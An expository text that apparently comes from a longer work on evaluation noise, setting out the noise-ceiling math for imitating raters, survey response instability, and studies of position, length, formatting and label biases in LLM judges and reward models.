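In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should agree. They divide it into three kinds, illustrated here with examples from *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business. Level noise is variation between judges' averages, such as when some judges give longer sentences than others across all bank robberies. Pattern noise is variation in how judges respond to particular cases, such as when one underwriter prices a certain policy unusually high. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, such as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

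If raters score answers from 0 to 100, each score is a sum of four parts:

score = average for this answer + rater's level + rater's pattern on this answer + occasion

When the kinds of noise are independent, their variances add. If each has a standard deviation of 10 points, two raters' scores for the same answer will typically differ by about 24 points, and one rater's two scores for it by about 14.

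Kahneman became interested in noise through an experiment at an insurance company. In an interview quoted in *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), he recalls that the company made up routine cases for the experiment. Several underwriters then assessed the same cases. According to getAbstract, a publisher of book summaries, the median difference between their estimates for the same case was 55%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* reports that this was five times what the executives had expected.

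If each underwriter assesses each case only once, comparing their averages reveals the level noise but can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. An underwriter who overprices one bakery may overprice every bakery, or may have been tired that morning. Sibony also combined different kinds of noise when he told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's performance. He attributed the other three quarters to all three kinds together.

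An imitator can correct for level noise with one extra number per rater if the company records who gave each mark. It can't learn occasion noise unless something in the record explains it. Pattern noise is the difficult case, because a rater's stable peculiarities could follow a short rule or no rule.

### Survey answers without stable opinions

Political scientists have studied occasion noise for decades by asking people the same question twice. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) found that Americans' answers to questions on some political issues were only weakly related from one interview to the next. The relation was about as strong over four years as over two, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made it weaker over the longer period.

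Converse explained this with a "black-and-white" model in which some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random each time. He later called the random answers non-attitudes, the term that Ghafouri and colleagues apply to ratings of chatbot greetings. He also considered whether ordinary people might have unusual belief systems. According to the encyclopedia entry *Philip Converse*, he replied that such people's views would at least be stable over time, and many of these answers were not.

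More recent evidence confirms the instability but suggests a different cause. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with a few similar questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% changed their answer. Few of them can have changed their minds within minutes, and they didn't seem to remember the question. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 participants mentioned a repeat.

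If the black-and-white model is right, 46% of these people were guessing, since half of all guessers would change their answer. Jenke and King reject this explanation because decades of research have found systematic preferences in survey answers. They also doubt that poor wording causes the instability, since improving the wording of four questions did not significantly reduce it. They argue that human choice is partly random even when people know what they prefer.

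To test this, they told participants that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country than candidate B. Participants then voted in races for four offices, with the same odds in each. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of a good result, but 45% of participants did not do so. The average across eight experiments of this kind was 50.5%. This is weaker evidence of randomness than it seems, because a person could consistently give the less promising candidate one vote in four, which isn't the rational choice but would give the same result on every repeat.

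In Converse's account, the randomness is concentrated in some people's answers, while in Jenke and King's it is spread more widely. Both accounts can produce the same 23%, but they imply different limits on how well an imitator can do.

### Deriving the noise ceiling

Suppose a rater has no memory of earlier marks and marks a certain answer "harmful" with probability p each time. Let a be the probability of the more likely verdict, so a is the larger of p and 1 − p. The best possible imitator always predicts that verdict and is right with probability a. The rater gives the same verdict twice if both marks are the likely one or both are the unlikely one:

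r = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If the rater is equally uncertain about every answer, this is the imitator's highest possible accuracy. Usually some answers are clearer than others, and we know only the average repeat rate. Two facts then set the limits:

- For every answer, a − r = (2a − 1)(1 − a), which is never negative. The best accuracy is therefore at least as high as the repeat rate. The two are equal only if the rater is completely certain about some answers and tosses a coin on the rest.
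- The formula for a rises with r but flattens as it rises. A mixture of clear and unclear answers therefore can't have a higher average a than the formula gives for the average r.

Writing r now for the average repeat rate, we get

r ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

For r = 0.8, the noise ceiling is between 80% and about 89%. The table compares these two extremes and shows what would happen if the company collected four independent marks on every answer.

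| | Coin tosses on 40% of answers, certainty on the rest | The same uncertainty about every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater repeats a verdict | 80% | 80% |
| Best possible accuracy | 80% | 89% |
| All four marks agree | 65% | 62% |
| Marks split three to one | 20% | 32% |
| Marks split two to two | 15% | 6% |

A third mark would not help distinguish these cases. The probability that all three marks agree is 1 − 3p(1 − p), and the repeat rate also depends only on p(1 − p). With four marks, the share of even splits shows where the rater falls between the extremes. In Jenke and King's surveys, 77% of answers stayed the same, so the limits are 77% if Converse's model is right and 87% if everyone is equally uncertain.

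An imitator that predicts 80% of this rater's marks may therefore have learned everything there is to learn, or it may be nine points below the best possible accuracy. If it predicts 75%, it has certainly missed something. If it predicts 85%, it agrees with the rater more often than the rater's own second mark does, but it still isn't a perfect copy, because a good imitator always predicts the more likely verdict and the rater sometimes gives the other one. If an imitator reportedly reaches 95%, we should suspect a measurement error, or that the imitator has information besides the answer, such as the wording of the form.

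The calculation assumes that repeats are independent. A rater who remembers the first mark will repeat it too often, which makes the ceiling look higher than it is. Real changes of opinion make it look lower. *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (Hill, 2001) adds a third group, people who change their opinion for good reasons, to Converse's two. A rater who becomes stricter after new guidance belongs in this group, and an imitator that knows the date of each mark could predict the change.

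### How often raters of AI outputs agree

*Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review of studies in which people label text, found that few of them report whether a person gives the same label when shown the same text again.

An exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two chatbot answers to one of their own past questions. The chatbot had used stored facts about the person for only one of the answers. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

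The same team trained a reward model that adds up 12 weighted features, and tested it on the "much better" comparisons of people it had not been trained on. It predicted 72.8% of their choices, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge without training. The reward model may have little room to improve, because a repeat rate of 73.9% implies a maximum accuracy between 74% and 85%. This comparison is rough, because the repeat rate comes from only 46 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 13 points, and because the yes/no formula ignores the option to answer "about the same".

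Published agreement figures for safety labels usually compare two people. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided whether an AI system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 items, and agreed on 85.5%. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts assessed the actions of AI agents that operate phones, and agreed on 85% of 40 borderline cases. Agreement was lower in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), where a second radiologist labelled answer options without seeing the first one's labels. The two agreed on 79.4% of labels for "unsafe", 61.7% for "contradiction" and 59.8% for "high-risk".

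Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. Nearly two thirds of the labels on which the annotators in *Guarding with Judgment* agreed were "allow". If two raters each mark 90% of answers acceptable at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), annotators with a background in AI safety had an average kappa of 0.85 on one broad group of tasks but 0.63 on malicious image editing. The harmful purpose of an edit is sometimes hard to see in the edited picture, so some of this disagreement probably comes from missing information.

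The ceiling formula also works for agreement between people, if we treat them as random draws from a large pool. It then limits the accuracy of an imitator that isn't told whose judgment it is predicting. If the two radiologists are typical, such an imitator's best possible accuracy on "high-risk" labels is between 60% and 72%. An imitator that is told which radiologist it is copying could do better, but only to the extent that the two disagree in stable ways that it can learn.

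### Personal taste as a mixture of shared factors

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's tastes differ along a few shared dimensions. They write the score that user i gives to answer y for prompt x as

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λᵢJφJ(x, y)

Each φ is a base reward function shared by all users, and might measure something like formality or conciseness. The λ's are the user's personal weights, and J is the number of base functions. The model converts the difference in score between two answers into a probability of choosing one of them, as ordinary reward models do.

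To learn the base functions, the team arranges past choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A standard matrix method finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table, and a neural network starts from these patterns. For a new user, the program has to estimate only the weights. It asks about the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain given the user's earlier choices. Fifteen such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

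A model trained only on one user's answers needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as the factor model. On simulated conversations about values, using more than six base functions brought little improvement. At eight bits per weight, a user's six weights take up only 48 bits, so almost all of the information about that user's taste is in functions that other users helped to train.

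However, most of these users were simulated. In one dataset, GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven opposed pairs such as "verbose or concise", so their tastes were low-dimensional by construction. Tastes this simple should take little data to learn once the relevant features are known, so the need for over 500 comparisons suggests that finding those features from scratch is hard. In the other dataset, GPT-4o answered on behalf of about 1,500 real people, using their profiles. The finding about six functions may therefore describe differences between GPT-4o's simulations rather than between the people themselves. Shenfeld and colleagues say they used simulation because most available datasets don't have several people judging the same pair.

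They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (uncertainty range 57% to 77%). Some nearly always preferred the personalised answer, while others were close to indifferent. The volunteers compared personalised answers only with the default, so part of the gain could come from changes that almost anyone would like.

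### Shared dimensions or private exceptions

Two hypothetical companies each have a hundred raters. At the first, the raters all use the same six features but weigh them differently. At the second, they all follow the same rule, but each rater reverses its verdict on a random tenth of the answers, chosen independently for each rater. Every rater at both companies always gives the same answer the same verdict, and the rate of agreement between raters could be the same at both.

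An imitator can learn a new rater's weights at the first company from a modest number of marks. At the second company, a list of one rater's exceptions among ten thousand answers would take about 4,700 bits and would not help predict the rater's mark on the next answer. The imitator would stay at 90% accuracy no matter how many marks it had, even though the rater's repeat rate is 100%. Step 4 of the four-step argument would then fail for the personal part of judgment.

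Human data give some support to the idea that judges share dimensions. Goldberg modelled his clinicians fairly well by weighting the same 11 scores differently for each, though patterned rules suited many of them better. Li and colleagues also found some shared structure in people's harm ratings. The weight people put on harm to children, for instance, varied slightly with political affiliation. Adapting AI safety models to individual raters made predictions more accurate but left much room for improvement.

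But raters' known traits explain little of the variation. In Li and colleagues' analysis, features of the prompts accounted for 27.3% of the variance in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. These trait effects raise or lower all of a person's ratings together, so they account only for level noise. Weights learned from a person's own ratings might capture more than demographics do, because two people of the same age, education and politics can still care about different harms.

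The evidence therefore suggests that the personal differences researchers have been able to explain fall along a few shared dimensions. Much of the variation is still unexplained, and private exceptions could account for some of it. In a single round of ratings, such as Li and colleagues collected, a private exception looks the same as a slip. If the rater marks the prompt again, the exception will recur, while a slip usually won't.

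## Tests of position, length and other surface cues in language-model judges

Developers now widely use large language models, called LLM judges, to grade or compare outputs in place of human raters. Researchers have many times given these judges the same comparison repeatedly, changing one detail to see whether the verdict changes. They can do this because a language model keeps no memory between requests. A person who marks a prompt twice may remember the first mark, which makes it hard to separate stable habits from slips.

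Most LLM judges are ordinary chatbots with a special prompt. The prompt contains a user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions to choose the better one. The model writes a reply, and a program finds the chosen letter in it. Other judges score one answer at a time against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In both cases the verdict depends on the prompt, the model's parameters and some randomness in which tokens (words or parts of words) the model generates. Nothing here corresponds to a human rater's mood or fatigue, so an imitator can in principle be given all the information the judge had.

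### How researchers isolate a cue

Researchers test for position bias by swapping the two answers and asking the judge again. A judge that picks A both times is choosing by position, since A now holds the other answer. They test other cues by changing one surface feature while trying to keep the content the same. They might pad an answer with repetition, add headings and bold text, or attach a false note about who wrote it and when. In one test from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), a short answer about the price of a pen becomes a long one that begins "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book".

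The result of a bias test can depend on which answer gets the cue. If a judge favors longer answers, padding the worse answer can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, while padding the better answer does no harm. A judge that favors shorter ones is misled only when the better answer is padded, so a test that pads only the worse answer will make it look unbiased. CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, pads only the worse answer, so Lukassen and colleagues, who build on it, added a test that pads the better one.

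They also allow for inconsistency, since a judge may change its verdict when it gets the same prompt again. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on a plain repetition from the share that change when they add the cue, and call the difference the excess. If 26 verdicts in 100 change with the cue and 10 change without it, the excess is 16. This slightly understates the bias, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the cue caused. If chance and the cue act independently, the cue in this example affects 20 verdicts in 100.

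### Position and length from 2023 to 2026

Lianmin Zheng and co-authors made LLM judges popular in 2023 with a benchmark called MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. They also described biases towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and the judge's own writing. The same year, Keita Saito and co-authors found that LLM judges favour longer answers more than people do.

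Lukassen and colleagues included two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They compared these with eight typed decision models, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. Most are language models that a company has fine-tuned for the purpose. A typical typed decision model costs 37 times less per verdict than a typical LLM judge from 2026. The table gives the excess, in verdicts per 100.

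| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges from 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Well-known model's name on the worse answer, weaker model's name on the better | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
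| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared in newer LLM judges, and the effect of length has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 95% when the better answer was padded and fell to 72% when the worse one was. The 2026 judges penalize padding, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. A model trained to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts would therefore learn the opposite length preference from today's judges.

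Results for models from 2024 and 2025 are more mixed. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong when a cue was added. Length reversed 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 53% and 10%, respectively. The small model Qwen3-8B did badly on both tests, with 41% reversed by length and 46% by the swap.

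These percentages include changes that repetition alone would have caused. Over all twelve cues, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 verdicts in 100. The cues therefore reduced its accuracy much less than the percentages suggest. GPT-3.5 Turbo's net loss was about 22 in 100.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, all of which have newer successors. He paired short answers with versions almost three times as long that added no facts. The share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one ranged from +0.44 for Llama to −0.12 for Claude. When he cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. A judge that simply liked length would prefer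 the complete versions too, so this second test is informative mainly about Claude and GPT-4o, which had not favoured the padded answers.

### Formatting, tone and invented citations

In Soumik's tests, formatting affected every judge more than position did, and every judge except Llama more than length did. He gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, and showed each version in both positions. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

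The Arena data showed that people also like formatting, so judges might share part of this preference with their users. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Two people are too few to establish the size of the gap between people and judges, but it is probably real for the judges near the top of that range.

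The large effects of tone in the table are harder to interpret. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. Nobody asked people to judge the rewritten answers. One angry rewrite begins with a question about whether everything really has to be spelled out, which a human rater would plausibly mark down as well. Rewriting can also make an answer less clear, and the better answers were better because they were clearer.

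Tests with invented citations are also hard to interpret, because a judge that penalises an absurd quotation may be applying the intended standard correctly. In one such citation, Nelson Mandela comments in an interview on the last step in a young bird's development. Most of the judges penalised answers with invented citations, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded them. The results on position are easier to interpret, because swapping two answers doesn't change the quality of either.

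### Labels that the explanations leave out

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, added one sentence about each answer without changing the answers themselves. For example, they claimed that the first answer dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. They then swapped the added claims and asked again. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both now superseded), each judged 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people.

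GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when it had the "2025" label and in 42% when the labels were exchanged. The table shows this difference, in percentage points, for each pair of labels.

| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human expert or unknown source | 18 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
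| Human or unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With 100 pairs, a difference of four points is a net change of four verdicts, which could easily be due to chance. The larger differences are more convincing, and they may understate the effect, because verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that a faithful judge should ignore who wrote an answer and when. That standard is too strict for factual questions, because an explanation that really dated from 1950 would be more likely to be out of date.

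Their finding about the explanations does not depend on that point. The judges had to give a reason for every verdict, and none of the reasons mentioned the labels. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, much as the people in Wu's experiment gave reasons for choices they had not made. Newer judges can mention such a cue. In a reply that Lukassen and colleagues print, Claude Sonnet 5.5 notes the claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, says that popularity isn't accuracy, and chooses the other answer. We can't infer from one reply how often this happens.

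A model trained to imitate the judge can learn the effect of a label if it receives the whole prompt. The judge's explanations don't mention the label, which is a bigger problem for a company that wants to know what its judge responds to. The company can't find this out by reading the explanations, so it has to change the label and compare the verdicts.

### Reading the verdict from the first token

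A program can get a model's verdict without waiting for a written reply. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible first token, so the program can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" and take the larger. This method is fast and always produces a verdict, but Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that it exaggerates position bias. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and three sizes of Qwen3, all small open models well behind current ones.

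Sometimes the model's most likely first token was the start of its reasoning rather than one of the allowed answers. How often this happened varied with the answer labels and the benchmark. On technical questions, Qwen3-8B's most likely first token was a verdict in both orders for 51% of pairs when the allowed answers were X and Y, and for 68% when they were 1 and 2. On a benchmark of short instructions, it was a verdict in both orders for every pair.

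Villuri and colleagues collected 924 cases, all from Qwen3 models, in which the judge was not ready to give a verdict. When they forced a verdict by taking the more probable letter, swapping the order of the two answers reversed it in 89.7% of cases. When they let the model write its reply and took the verdict from that, the swap reversed it in 47.5%. In 827 of the 829 reversals among the forced verdicts, the judge chose whichever answer came first both times. These counts imply that always predicting the first answer would match about 95% of the forced verdicts.

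That rule is as simple as a verdict function can be, but it is useless as a standard because it is right exactly half the time when each pair appears in both orders. The written verdicts were not much better. Their reversal rate of 47.5% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and both methods had near-chance accuracy on these pairs. The forced reading therefore replaces verdicts that are close to random with a consistent rule. This has little effect on overall accuracy, which differed by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten conditions tested. It makes a large difference to an imitator, however, because a consistent rule can be learned and random guesses can't.

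The same network can therefore give different verdicts depending on how a program reads its output. Even when a model's answer begins with one letter, the reasoning that follows may conclude in favor of the other, which happened in up to 5.5% of the cases checked. A company that trains a model to imitate a mixture of forced and written verdicts needs to record which method produced each one.

### What a judge's activations contain

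When a judge gives the wrong verdict, the network may lack the information needed for the right one, or may contain it without using it in the output. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for that information in 50 judges from 21 families of open-weight models, whose published parameters let researchers record their activations. They tested the judges mainly on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer in each pair looks better on the surface.

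The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of these pairs, even after averaging over both orders. On the easy part of the benchmark, half of the judges reached 89% or more. Without changing the judge, Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the judge's activations. The probe agreed with 84.6% of the labels on pairs it had not seen.

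The probe may also have learned a surface cue. The shorter answer is correct in about 80% of these pairs, so a rule that always picks it does far better than the judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed from the activations whatever they could predict from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. On a subset with balanced lengths, a probe scored 68.4% and the judges' verdicts scored 48.2%.

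A little over half of the probe's advantage over chance therefore remains after these controls. The controls could be too weak, because they cover only the features the team measured, or too strong, because removing everything related to length may also remove some real information about quality.

The probe learned from human labels that the judges did not have, so its accuracy does not show that the judges already contained the right answer but did not output it. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can extract, activations that influence the verdict, and information that the judge uses to reach it. They claim evidence for only the first two. The probe does support the conditional form of step 1 of the four-step argument, since it shows that a simple function of features in a pretrained network can predict human preferences moderately well, even where surface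 cues mislead.

The researchers tested what influences the verdicts of 41 judges by editing the models' activations as they ran. Switching off a few attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text) reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Deleting the part of the activations that represents length removed most of the length bias, which went from 0.41 to −0.11 on their scale. Both biases thus depend on fairly small parts of the network's internal activity, as we would expect of simple cues. But removing the length bias did not change agreement with the human labels, so the judges did not fall back on a better way of judging.

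Length also doesn't fully describe these verdicts. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be right on about 20% of the adversarial pairs, but these judges were right on 45.6%. Even if they got all of that 20% right, they must have chosen the shorter answer on about 25% of all pairs to reach that score. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore match at most about 75% of their verdicts, and something more complicated produces the rest.

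### Where the probe does not help

The probe's advantage varied widely between benchmarks. The table shows six of the eight the team used. "Length alone" is the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the two answers and trained on the benchmark's own labels.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict in one order | Verdict averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
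| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

A probe improves on the verdicts more on benchmarks where length alone better predicts the labels. Across the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation is 0.90. Part of this relationship is expected, because a probe trained on human labels can also learn the length cue, and will gain most where that cue works best. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length does not predict the labels, the probe does the same as or worse than averaging the verdicts over both orders.

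Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked at two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. They expected the probe to have no advantage there, since a judge that sees only one answer can't prefer it for coming first or for being longer than its rival. The probe had none. This fits the idea that a clear rubric removes the surface cues, but the evidence is thin. Each task had only 80 human scores, and a judge can still give higher scores to longer answers seen separately. All the correlations they report for these tasks are also close to zero, for the final layer (−0.006 and 0.013) and for the probe (0.017 and −0.053), so the probe may have had no advantage because nothing in these judges tracked the human scores.

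### Corrections and their measured effect

The most common correction for position bias is to average over both orders. This removes the bias because each answer appears once in each slot, but it requires judging each pair twice and doesn't improve the remaining judgment. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiments, it raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 57.7% to 62.5% but slightly lowered accuracy on the adversarial pairs, apparently because position bias had been masking some of the length bias. For the typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues found changes between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points, and only the largest gain was clearly distinguishable from zero.

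A cruder version declares a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Soumik found that this raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the judge, but lowered it on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Some of the loss on LLMBar comes from the scoring, because one answer is always better and a tie is therefore always wrong, while a random choice between the two would be right half the time. MT-Bench allows ties in its human labels, so declaring one can be correct.

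Soumik's results also show that testing judges with identical answers can miss position bias, because a judge that rates identical answers as equal may still change its verdict on different answers when their order is swapped. When he gave judges two identical answers, none favoured either slot by more than 0.04 on his scale. Yet under the tie rule, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench comparisons, and on only 12.5% when a more detailed prompt made its verdicts more consistent.

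Changing the prompt has a modest effect. Across 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that telling judges to ignore length and position raised accuracy from 56.8% to 61.7%, while a probe with 256 human labels reached 68.2%. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge they tested to ignore order and length, but the typed decision models still had a position bias and the 2026 LLM judges still penalised padding. In Soumik's tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's agreement with human labels on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

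Yann Dubois and co-authors proposed in 2024 that benchmarks control for length by statistically adjusting each model's win rate after the judging. This makes rankings of models fairer but does not correct individual verdicts, which are what an imitator learns from. The company can balance the lengths in the data it collects, as it can with human raters, although that means discarding comparisons.

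### Imitating a biased judge

Suppose a judge adds up its reasons for and against an answer in log-odds, as a logistic regression does, and moving the answer to the other slot subtracts 0.5 from the total. An answer with a 55% chance of winning drops to 43% and loses, while one with a 95% chance drops only to 92%. A single weight can describe a constant shift like this, which reverses only close calls. The typed decision models mostly behave this way. Excluding emotional tone and citations on the better answer, the cues reversed 30% of the verdicts the models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

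Using one constant for each cue's effect is still too simple, because different judges tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues found that when a cue changed one judge's verdict, a second judge's verdict changed on the same prompt about 27% of the time, compared with 10% otherwise. Susceptibility therefore depends partly on the text, in a way that models share, and an imitator that starts from a similar pretrained model may well learn the same pattern.

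LLM judges are also more consistent than people, so an imitator faces less noise. The five 2026 judges repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on varied user questions, and six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7%. The comparable rate was 68% for the people who judged chatbot answers to questions they had asked themselves. The bounds derived for human raters imply that the best possible imitator would match the least consistent of the five LLM judges between 91% and 95% of the time, and the most consistent between 98% and 99% of the time.

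Bias and noise can look alike if we only count reversals. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the typed decision model Clef changed 13.9% of its verdicts, and Qwen3.8-27B, the language model it is built on, changed 14.8%. But when the order stayed the same, Qwen3.8-27B still changed about 9% of its verdicts, while Clef changed none. Most of Qwen's reversals may be unpredictable, but a model trained to imitate Clef could learn to predict Clef's reversals if given the order of the answers. Without the order, Clef's reversals would look like noise too. As with human order effects, if position affects the verdict, the imitator needs it as an input, and for an LLM judge the order is always recorded.

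All of this makes step 4 of the argument easier to satisfy for LLM judges than for people, partly because of the LLM judges' faults. An imitator of a judge that favors markdown will learn to favor it too, which will raise its agreement with the judge. The company can remove a learned position bias afterwards by averaging the imitator's predictions over both orders, because an answer's position is unrelated to its quality. It can't treat length the same way, because Soumik's judges were right to prefer the complete answers to the shortened ones. An imitator that ignored everything related to length would lose some of the judgment that the company wanted to copy.

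## How well trained models reproduce evaluators' verdicts

The most direct way to test step 4 of the four-step argument is to train an imitator on some of an evaluator's verdicts and check how well it predicts the rest. This test doesn't require knowing whether the evaluator's rule is short or which functions networks favour. But the result depends on which verdicts the researchers hold back. If they hold back a random tenth of the company's marks, the imitator is tested on the same topics and chatbots it was trained on, so its accuracy is only weak evidence of how well it will predict the marks for next year's chatbot.

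### Reward models and human agreement

*DualEval* (2026) includes a test of two reward models on pairs of chatbot answers where a person had clearly chosen one over the other. The table shows how often each model picked the same answer as the person.

| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
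| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of four to eight points, and the public model's result on coding is barely distinguishable from guessing. Leaving out ties also makes the task easier because it removes pairs that people found hard to tell apart.

Whether 74% is good depends on how often people agree about the same pairs. In 2022, Long Ouyang and co-authors at OpenAI reported both human agreement and model accuracy for the reward model behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Two raters chose the same answer 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters who had supplied its training data, and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. If these raters are typical of a larger pool, the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy possible for a model that isn't told whose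 choice it is predicting, is between 73% and 84%. The reward model could therefore have been almost at the ceiling or as much as eleven points below it. Its slightly lower accuracy on new raters suggests that most of what it learned was common to the group.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) fine-tuned ten pretrained models on HH-RLHF and tested them on other pairs from the same dataset. All ten had an AUC below 0.74. They then gave the models four extra features of each answer: its length, whether it refused the request, a toxicity score and its similarity to the prompt. Every model improved, and the best reached 0.84. The larger reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on this dataset scored 0.79, although the two teams may have calculated AUC differently.

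A program can compute all four features from text that the models already had, so training failed to extract available information. Length is about as simple as a function of a text can be, so this may be another case, like copying, of a short function that is hard for networks to learn.

### How accuracy grows with more verdicts

*ResponseRank* (2025) reports how reward models' scores change with the amount of training data. An ordinary reward model scored 33.2% when trained on a tenth of the available comparisons, 46.2% on half of them and 52.6% on all of them. The test must be harder than a choice between two answers, where guessing would score 50%. The last fifth of the data added only one point, which is within the margin of error.

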